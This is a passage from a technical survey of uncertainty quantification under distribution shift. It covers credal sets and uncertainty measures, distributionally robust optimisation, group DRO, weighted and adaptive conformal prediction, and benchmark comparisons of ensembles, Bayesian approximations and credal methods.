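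The agent with a credal set keeps every crash probability whose likelihood is at least 15% of the best one's. The highest probability it keeps for a cell is 0.85 after one safe crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. This agent always took the detour and never crashed, but the detour lowered its expected reward by about 6 points. It could rely on the detour because the record contained 1,000 safe crossings of every ordinary cell. Even then, the worst-case crash probability for the whole detour was 4.6%, and with a much shorter record the detour would have looked dangerous too.

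### Measuring the spread

To rank inputs by uncertainty, an analyst has to reduce each input's set or second-order distribution to a single number. Manchingal (2025) complains in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that different kinds of model are hard to compare because they come with different measures. The next table applies six measures to the three-class example. The first three treat the models as an equally weighted distribution, and the other three use the interval set.

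| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Entropy of the average minus average entropy | 0.12 bits |
| Label-wise variance | Variance of each class probability, added over the classes | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | Total distance of the models from the best central distribution | 0.5 |
| Entropy difference | Highest minus lowest entropy in the set | 0.29 bits |
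| Generalised Hartley | Average log₂ of the number of classes left open | 0.44 bits |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event | 0.4 |

The Wasserstein measure defines the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Model 2 can serve as the centre because it is 0.2 from model 1 and 0.3 from model 3, and no other centre gives a smaller total distance.

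When all one knows is that the outcome is one of n classes, the uncertainty is log₂ n. The generalised Hartley measure extends this to interval sets by dividing a total mass of 1 among groups of classes, using the lower probability of every group. In the example, single classes receive 0.5 in total, pairs receive 0.6, and the group of all three receives −0.1, which corrects for overlap between the pairs. Multiplying each mass by log₂ of the group's size and adding the results gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.44 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for complete ignorance about three classes. The calculation covers every group of classes, and there are 1,024 groups for ten classes and more than a million for twenty.

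A weakness of entropy-based measures such as mutual information and the entropy difference is that they can change when all the candidate distributions move together without changing their spread. Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same in this case. The following table uses two classes and two models, and the ends of the interval are the models' probabilities for the first class.

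| Interval | Mutual information | Entropy difference | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the same interval from the middle of the probability range to its edge makes mutual information almost four times as large and the entropy difference about 25 times as large. The entropy difference is also the same for an interval from 0.5 to 1 as for complete ignorance, which is the interval from 0 to 1. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the interval's width, so they have neither defect.

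### Same predictions, two representations

Wang and colleagues used these six measures to compare second-order distributions and interval sets built from the same predictions. The predictions came from six kinds of base model: deep ensembles, three versions of them that need less computation (including BatchEnsemble), mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. The ensembles had four or five members, and the other two methods made ten passes for each input. They trained every model ten times.

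Six of the 14 benchmarks tested selective prediction, and the other eight tested the detection of unfamiliar or corrupted images. The class prediction always came from the average of the models, so the measures affected only which cases were declined or flagged.

For each base model, the researchers compared every pair of measures over the ten runs with a statistical test at the 5% level. A measure gained a point for each significant win and lost one for each significant loss. With five rivals and six base models, its net score on a benchmark could range from −30 to 30. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks, with net scores in brackets. The main figure is accuracy averaged over all rejection rates for selective prediction and AUROC for detection.

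| Measure | Selective prediction, tissue images from new hospitals | Detection, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Detection, clothing against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.964 (−19) | 0.766 (−25) | 0.907 (3) |
| Label-wise variance | 0.967 (−6) | 0.769 (−21) | 0.894 (−28) |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.968 (30) | 0.817 (18) | 0.913 (−2) |
| Entropy difference | 0.961 (−29) | 0.780 (−8) | 0.931 (29) |
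| Generalised Hartley | 0.968 (12) | 0.830 (30) | 0.917 (12) |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.968 (12) | 0.804 (6) | 0.909 (−14) |

Which representation did better depended on the measure. The Wasserstein distance, which uses the weighted distribution, had the highest net score on all six selective-prediction benchmarks. The generalised Hartley measure, which uses the set, came first on seven of the eight detection benchmarks. The entropy difference came last on every selective-prediction benchmark but first at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs with networks trained on images of clothing.

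The net scores show how consistent a difference is, but not how large. On the tissue images, the Wasserstein distance won every comparison, but its lead over the generalised Hartley measure was only 0.0003. Wang and colleagues expected small gaps in selective prediction, because the models were already accurate and often decline much the same cases whichever measure is used.

The gaps in detection were larger, but much of the difference came from the choice of measure. On house numbers, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.817 without changing the representation. Switching to the set with the generalised Hartley measure added another 0.013. Comparing mutual information for distributions with the generalised Hartley measure for sets would therefore overstate the benefit of sets, because most of the gain comes from the measure.

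The comparison tests only ranking, and only for interval sets built from a few predictions. It does not test whether the intervals contain the true probabilities, or whether people make better decisions using lower expectations than using averages. Neither representation can recover a possibility that all the networks missed. For example, when the bank's loan models all give the same outdated default rate, all six measures are zero.

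## Sets built around an anticipated shift: robust optimisation and conformal prediction

A set built from trained models leaves out any change that all of them miss. An analyst who expects a particular change, such as more patients from a small group, can instead use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which builds a set of distributions around that change and trains a model to do as well as possible on the worst of them. Conformal prediction returns a set of outcomes rather than distributions, and the set contains the true outcome at a chosen rate as long as new cases resemble old ones. When they don't, the analyst can often restore the guarantee, but only by specifying what has changed or by observing new outcomes.

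### Minimising the worst expected loss

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, DRO chooses the parameters w by solving

minimise over w the maximum over Q in A of E_Q[loss of w]

where A is the ambiguity set, the distributions that the analyst considers possible in deployment. In effect, it applies the maximin rule to the choice of a model.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.9 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.18. If the minority could make up 5% to 50% of cases in deployment, the expected loss ranges from 0.14 to a worst case of 0.5. A second model has losses of 0.25 and 0.4 on the same two groups. Its average is higher, at 0.265, but its worst case is only 0.325. Ordinary training would select the first model and DRO the second. If the minority's share could not exceed 15%, the worst cases would be 0.22 and 0.27, and DRO would select the first model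 too.

### Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

An analyst who can't name the groups that may grow can include every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, covers sets that limit a φ-divergence to a radius r:

Σ P(z) φ(Q(z)/P(z)) ≤ r

Here z is an input and its outcome. Setting φ(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. In a χ² ball, the worst expected loss is the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss, if r is small enough to keep every probability above zero. The first model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.24, so a radius of 1.78 gives a worst expected loss of 0.18 + 1.33 × 0.24 = 0.5. This is the same as the expected loss when the minority grows to half of all cases.

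The distributions in these balls can differ from P in how often a case occurs, but they can't include new cases. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that the KL and χ² divergences are infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with probability 0 under P. If a driving record contains no crashes, every distribution in a ball around it gives crashes a probability of 0. The agent with a credal set on the simulated drive could allow for crashes because its likelihood test measured KL divergence in the opposite direction.

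A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability has to move. Moving 10% of the probability by 3 units costs 0.3, so the ball can include values that never occurred but lie near ones that did. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses such a ball for uncertain electricity prices. When the cost is linear in the price,

worst expected cost = expected cost + radius × |net amount traded|

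With a radius of €2, a plant that must buy 10 megawatt-hours at an expected price of €50 per megawatt-hour has a worst expected cost of €520. A plant that buys as much as it sells has no extra cost, so the robust plan trades less. For more complicated inputs, the analyst must also decide which cases count as close. The warning light that was off throughout training changes only a few pixels when it comes on, but it may signal a very different outcome.

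A model that is robust for one set of distributions may be fragile for another. In an example from *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a decision designed for one ambiguity set was less robust than the decision that minimised average cost when both were judged by a χ² set.

### Naming what may change

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, present a method for testing a finished model rather than training a new one. The analyst specifies which parts of the distribution may change. For a diagnostic model, the analyst might hold the patient population fixed and vary how often doctors order a certain blood test. The method then finds the subset of a given size, say 20% of the data, on which the model does worst under those restrictions.

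With no restrictions, the worst 20% in the two-group example consists of the whole minority and an equal number of majority cases, so its average loss is again 0.5. CreDRO's networks were similarly trained on the hardest examples in each batch. Holding a variable fixed excludes implausible populations. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs to a real diagnostic model vary, the worst subgroup's age distribution was very different from that of the original patients, but this did not happen when they varied only the test orders. They also point out that emergency department data can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that an emergency department never records.

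### Choosing the radius

When the Wasserstein radius is 0, the set contains only the distribution of the training sample, so robust optimisation is the same as ordinary training. A radius as large as the greatest distance between any two cases also allows distributions that put all the probability on a single case.

A purchasing problem from *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows how much this caution can raise a buyer's costs. Demand lies between 0 and 1, each unit ordered costs 1, and each unit of shortage costs 20. The best order covers demand 95% of the time. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, that order is 0.38 and the expected cost is 0.39. With a radius of 1, the buyer must allow for the possibility that demand is always 1, so they order 1 and pay 1.

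Forecasts can become useless in the same way. Suppose it has rained on 70% of days of a certain kind. If the true chance of rain could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, a forecast of 0.6 has the lowest worst-case log loss. If the chance could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, the best forecast by that measure is 0.5, which ignores most of what the record shows.

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the distribution that generated the training data with, say, 95% probability. This can require a very large ball. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that, when d is high, the necessary Wasserstein radius shrinks as N^(−1/d) for N observations in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

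Analysts therefore often test several radii on held-out or historical data. The power-plant study compared four, from 0.25 to 2. The purchasing study recalculated the best order for each radius and checked how often the actual cost stayed within the calculated worst case on batches of validation data. If no radius met the target, it enlarged the range. These procedures account for sampling error and past changes, but the analyst still has to judge whether the next change could be larger.

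### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, argued that training over large divergence balls optimises models for implausible distributions. They instead divided the training data into known groups and allowed any mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the first model in the two-group example has a worst-case loss of 0.9.

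The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), rescales all the weights so they add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, one update for each with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

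They tested it on three data sets, each with a misleading shortcut. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are a common but unreliable sign of contradiction.

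With the usual training settings, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but changed little on the other two datasets. The networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting had little effect. Their errors on the rare groups appeared only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or used a much stronger penalty on large weights. They also added C/√n to the loss of each group of n examples, because small groups are easier to overfit.

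The table shows test accuracy after tuning each method on validation data. Upweighting is a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often.

| Data set | Average: ordinary / upweighting / group DRO | Worst group: ordinary / upweighting / group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 95.1 / 93.5% | 63.7 / 88.0 / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 92.9 / 92.9% | 47.8 / 83.3 / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.2 / 81.4% | 66.4 / 64.8 / 77.7% |

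Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but none of it on MultiNLI.

Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from balancing the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups matched the best methods of the time. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that retraining only a network's last layer on class-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17%, without extra data or group labels for training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that balancing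 the groups themselves still brought consistent gains, though some balancing methods, including upweighting, could make worst-group accuracy collapse.

The choice of groups also affects whether group DRO helps. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), it improved worst-group accuracy with some groupings and reduced it with others.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the 1990s onwards. The most common version, split conformal prediction, turns any model's predictions into sets of outcomes:

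1. Divide the data in two and fit the model on one part.
2. For each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration set, compute a score that is higher the worse the prediction, such as the absolute error.
3. Choose a miss rate α. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

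With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4 degrees, a temperature forecast of 20 degrees becomes an interval from 16 to 24. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the class. A threshold of 0.7 then keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For the average of the three models in the earlier bet, those would be classes 1 and 2.

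The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones, such as the tosses of a coin for someone who doesn't know its bias and so learns about the next toss from each one.

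This guarantee holds even if the model is wrong or the prior is unreasonable. A poor model produces wider intervals, but they still contain 90% of outcomes. The width combines chance and ignorance, and in the temperature example it is the same for every input. Dividing each error by an ensemble's predicted spread makes the intervals wider where the spread is larger, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all cases.

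That average can hide large differences in coverage between easy and hard cases. Suppose intervals contain the outcome for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If deployment reverses the proportions, coverage falls to 75%, even though the model, the intervals and the relation between input and outcome haven't changed.

### Reweighting for covariate shift and label shift

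Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change by weighting each calibration score by w(x), the ratio of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. Shimodaira weighted training points by the same ratio. In the reversed example, easy cases get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard cases a weight of 4. The threshold becomes the 90th percentile of the weighted scores, including an infinite score that carries the new input's weight. If the ratio is correct and p(y|x) has not changed, coverage is again at least 90%.

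Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Using the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs and using its odds. Weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage, but the data had only five input variables, and weights are much harder to estimate for images or long texts.

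Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. A common formula for it, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 31 for 80 easy and 20 hard calibration cases with these weights. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another. If a new input has a weight above about 11, more than 10% of the total weight falls on the infinite score and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighted conformal prediction to shifts that depend on the training data, as happens when a laboratory uses a model's predictions to choose its next experiments.

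Label shift requires a different ratio, the outcome's new frequency divided by its old one. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each calibration case by this ratio. In the clinic, where flu rises from 5% to 30% of patients, flu cases get a weight of 6 and other cases a weight of 0.74. Because the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the method computes a separate threshold for each possible diagnosis.

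The analyst can estimate the new flu rate without new diagnoses. If 80% of flu patients and 10% of others have a fever, and 31% of all patients now have one, then 30% must have flu. In tests on wine-quality data, weights estimated from unlabelled data restored most of the lost coverage, but coverage stayed slightly below the target. All of this assumes label shift. The same rise in fevers could instead be a covariate shift. In that case, a patient with a fever would still have a 30% chance of flu rather than 77%.

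Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on unlabelled deployment inputs by using the classifier's own predictions as labels. They randomise some of these labels according to the classifier's uncertainty. On three image data sets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how far the features of each class have moved.

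### Allowing for a shift of limited size

An analyst who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can instead assume a limit on its size and widen the intervals in advance. Suppose no kind of case (an input with its outcome) becomes more than four times as common in deployment. A threshold that misses 2.5% of calibration cases will then miss at most 10% of deployment cases. For Gaussian errors, the intervals are 36% wider than ordinary 90% intervals, whether or not a shift occurs.

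A Wasserstein limit on the scores works similarly. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), adding r to the threshold preserves coverage for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius r. If each temperature error could grow by at most 1 degree, the interval's half-width would rise from 4 to 5 degrees. This brings back the problem of choosing a radius. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses such enlarged thresholds for planning in changed environments.

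The analyst can also keep the intervals unchanged and calculate how much coverage they might lose. A common measure of the shift is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of at most ρ reduces the guaranteed coverage by at most ρ. Reversing the proportions of easy and hard cases is a shift of 0.6, so the bound guarantees 30% coverage, although actual coverage was 75%.

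*C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems with a coverage target of 88% and tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but that minimum is so low that the result is weak evidence of robustness.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a bound on the loss of coverage that also applies under gradual change. The analyst fixes weights in advance, giving more weight to calibration cases expected to resemble the new one. If the cases are independent, coverage falls by at most twice the weighted average of the calibration cases' total-variation distances from the new case. Suppose each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next one in time. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step, coverage falls by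 at most 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, the bound is 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases since the change, so coverage could fall by up to 37 points after 100 cases but only 5 points after 300.

They tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and its coverage fell most during a long period when transfers were harder to predict. Weighting recent errors more heavily raised coverage to 89.0% but increased the average interval width from 0.565 to 0.606. Also giving recent records more weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 89.3% and reduced the width to 0.527. The ordinary method covered 89.9% when the same records were put in random order, which suggests that changes over time caused its undercoverage.

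These weights require less knowledge than a density ratio, because the analyst only needs to know roughly which cases are still relevant. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, the original guarantee still holds, whereas the covariate-shift method has no such guarantee when its weights are wrongly estimated. But Barber and colleagues note that if no past case resembles the new one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

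### Correcting from new outcomes

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each forecast, the method updates the miss rate it uses to set the next threshold:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, and err_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

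The long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of outcomes, including one with concept shift, but convergence can be slow. With these settings, the guarantee allows the average miss rate to differ from the target by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.9 points after 20,000. A larger γ makes the intervals adapt faster but fluctuate more.

In tests on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed. Gibbs and Candès showed results for four stocks that they chose because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

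The guarantee covers only the average over time. A method that returned every possible outcome nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have 90% coverage. The updates also require the true outcome soon after each forecast. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower has defaulted.

Even with immediate outcomes, the correction may not give the bank the new default rate, which it needs to set its interest rates. When 10% of similar applicants default, the set containing only "repays" has 90% coverage. After the default rate rises to 25%, its coverage is 75%. To restore 90% coverage, the method has to return both "repays" and "defaults" for about 60% of these applicants, but the sets still don't show that the default rate is now 25%.

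## What benchmarks under shift have measured

Conformal guarantees no longer hold when a shift goes beyond what the analyst allowed for, and Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks offer no such guarantee. The case for using them on shifted data therefore rests on experiments. Since 2019, several large comparisons have scored many methods on the same data. Ensembles usually rank near the top, but the order of the other methods depends on the data set and on whether the researchers score the stated probabilities, the ranking of errors or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

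### Eighty kinds of image damage

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods on images, text and online advertising. They trained each method on ordinary data and then tested it on increasingly shifted data. They damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. The advertising task was to predict clicks from a data set of 37 million records. There they replaced categorical entries with random new ones at a chosen rate, to imitate categories that come and go over time.

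Six of the methods were a single network, a deep ensemble of ten, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and mean-field inference that affect only the last layer. The seventh, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's raw scores by a number T, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out familiar data. (This T is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior.) With two classes and a gap of 4 between their scores, the softmax gives the leading class 0.98, and T = 2 lowers this to 0.88, which is calibrated if the network is right on 88% of such inputs. On blurred images, the network may still produce gaps of 4 but be right only 60% of the time. The output would still be 0.88, but the correct T would be about 10, and finding it would require labelled blurred images.

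The table gives the median Brier score and median calibration error over all shifted versions of each data set. These Brier scores sum the squared errors for all classes, so they can reach 2.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier / calibration | ImageNet: Brier / calibration | Ad clicks: Brier / calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 / 0.127 | 0.733 / 0.102 | 0.385 / 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 / 0.049 | 0.726 / 0.072 | 0.391 / 0.113 |
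| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 / 0.034 | 0.754 / 0.043 | 0.373 / 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 / 0.136 | 0.723 / 0.071 | 0.379 / 0.100 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.363 / 0.064 | no result | 0.512 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 0.431 / 0.135 | 0.766 / 0.106 | 0.396 / 0.127 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 / 0.037 | 0.667 / 0.032 | 0.366 / 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well only under mild shift. At the lower quartile of the CIFAR-10 settings, its calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its error was 0.180, which was lower than the uncorrected network's 0.288 but higher than the ensemble's 0.110. On ad clicks, it made both scores worse.

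The ensemble had the best median Brier score on all three data sets, but it was no better calibrated than a single network on ad clicks. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than a single network but had a worse Brier score. On the most heavily shifted ad data, where the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the entries, dropout overtook the ensemble on Brier score too.

Mean-field inference gave the most erratic results. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, on heavily rotated or displaced ones. On ad clicks its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile. About a quarter of the records were clicks, so a model that always ruled out a click would score about 0.5, and training had probably produced a model close to that. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that how methods rank on digits is a poor guide to how they rank elsewhere.

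In the text test, researchers trained a network to sort messages from ten newsgroups, then tested it on messages from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions consistently had higher entropy on the new groups. In the DNA test, the researchers mixed bacterial sequences from ten familiar classes with sequences from 60 unseen ones. The ensemble did best again, but even its predictions with a stated probability of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

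Results on blurred images kept improving as the ensemble grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain. The earlier formula for averaged errors may explain this, since averaging five members removes 80% of the variance from errors that differ between members, while averaging ten removes 90% and averaging fifty removes 98%.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, which brought no gain under medium or heavy damage. They took this as a sign that the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size. In Abe and colleagues' study, a wide network matched an ensemble of four. The two results are compatible because doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, compared with ten times as many for an ensemble of ten, and because the 2019 test did not compare models with equal scores on familiar images.

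### Shifts from real applications

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison from artificially damaged data to WILDS, a collection of data sets whose shifts come from real applications. On six tasks, they tested deep ensembles, a range of Bayesian approximations, and ensembles of those approximations. For five of the tasks, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on a similar task.

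They also measured the direction of miscalibration. Ordinary calibration error uses the absolute gap in each bin, so it is the same for a model that claims too much and one that claims too little. Their signed version leaves out the absolute value. The bins then cancel, and the result is simply

overall accuracy − average confidence

where confidence is the probability of the predicted class. A negative value means overconfidence. A model that is right on 70% of inputs with an average confidence of 80% has a signed error of −0.10. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but in these experiments most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions, and the signed and unsigned errors were usually about the same size.

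| Task and shift | Most accurate | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of African areas from satellite images, worse of urban and rural | Ensembles, by a margin within the noise | Rank-1 inference best, and ensembles better than single approximations |
| Animal species, new camera sites | Ensembles, especially of SWAG or dropout networks | Laplace best of the single approximations, but its ensemble was the most underconfident |
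| Land use from satellite images, other years, worst region | Ensembles | Ensembles best, and mean-field ahead of SWAG and dropout among single approximations |
| Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | Ensembles | Ensembles best |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | Mean-field and rank-1 inference | SWAG least confident, dropout more overconfident than an ordinary network |
| Star ratings, new reviewers | Mean-field and rank-1 inference | Both more overconfident than an ordinary network, and SWAG underconfident |

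Rank-1 inference is a variational method that adds far fewer parameters than the mean-field version. The two methods were the most accurate on both text tasks but significantly less accurate than an ordinary network on the cell images. The Laplace approximation was well calibrated on animal photographs but lost accuracy on the land-use and cell tasks, and drawing more samples barely helped.

On the image tasks, ensembles of Bayesian networks improved only slightly on ordinary deep ensembles. On the text tasks, no kind of ensemble was more accurate than the corresponding single model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all started near the same pretrained weights and reached nearly the same solution, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated. But the image ensembles' members also started from shared weights, differing only in their last layers, and those ensembles still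 gained a lot over single models. Training length doesn't explain the difference either, since one image task took 97,000 updates and one text task took 84,000. Both text tasks used the DistilBERT architecture, so the failure may be specific to that architecture.

The signed error also shows how ensembles improve calibration. The highest class probability in an average prediction is never above the average of the members' highest probabilities, so ensembling never raises confidence. If it raises accuracy from 70% to 73% and lowers confidence from 80% to 72%, the signed error goes from −0.10 to +0.01. If the members had started out calibrated, with a confidence of 70%, the same changes would have left the ensemble underconfident by 0.11. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling almost always reduced overconfidence but tended to cause underconfidence when the models were already fairly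 well calibrated. Deployed networks are often overconfident under shift, so lowering confidence usually improves calibration, even if the ensemble has not detected anything unfamiliar.

They also compared the methods' predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with those of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. Single SWAG and dropout approximations came closer to the samples' predictions than deep ensembles did, which weakens the claim that ensembles approximate the posterior unusually well. The samples themselves predicted poorly on corrupted images, so being close to them doesn't show that a method predicts well under this shift.

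### Ranking errors when the probabilities are wrong

Under shift, the ability of uncertainty scores to rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones can hold up much better than accuracy or stated probabilities. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures until accuracy fell below 25%, and the uncertainty scores still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on clean pictures.

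For example, suppose a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on half of all images and 0.6 on the other half. On clean images it is right 90% and 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC for ranking errors is 0.70. Heavy noise then lowers the two accuracies to 40% and 10% without changing the probabilities it gives. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 25%, and the signed calibration error goes from 0 to −0.50. The AUROC is still exactly 0.70, because the odds of being right remain six times as high in the first half as in the second.

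Damage that makes every image harder can therefore ruin calibration and leave the ranking almost intact. The ranking is useful if someone can label a sample of the noisy images, because they can then replace a confidence of 0.9 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.1. Without labels, it gives limited protection, because it shows which answers to decline first but not how many to decline. An analyst who set the system to answer only at 0.9 would have seen 90% accuracy in testing but would get 40% in deployment, and the system would answer just as often.

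### Distributions and sets on ImageNet

The *probly* benchmark, by Hofman and colleagues, covers more ways of representing uncertainty than the earlier comparisons. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a 50-layer network three times for each method. They scored selective prediction by accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC. The "near" unfamiliar images included classes chosen because they resemble ImageNet's, and the "far" ones were textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals.

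| Method | Selective prediction | Near detection | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper (sets from an ensemble) | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
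| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

For selective prediction, the deep ensemble beat the single network by only 0.008, although it took about 25 hours to train on a graphics processor and the single network took about three. The test images in this comparison came from the same source as the training data, so the result does not show how well either model would choose when to decline to answer under shift.

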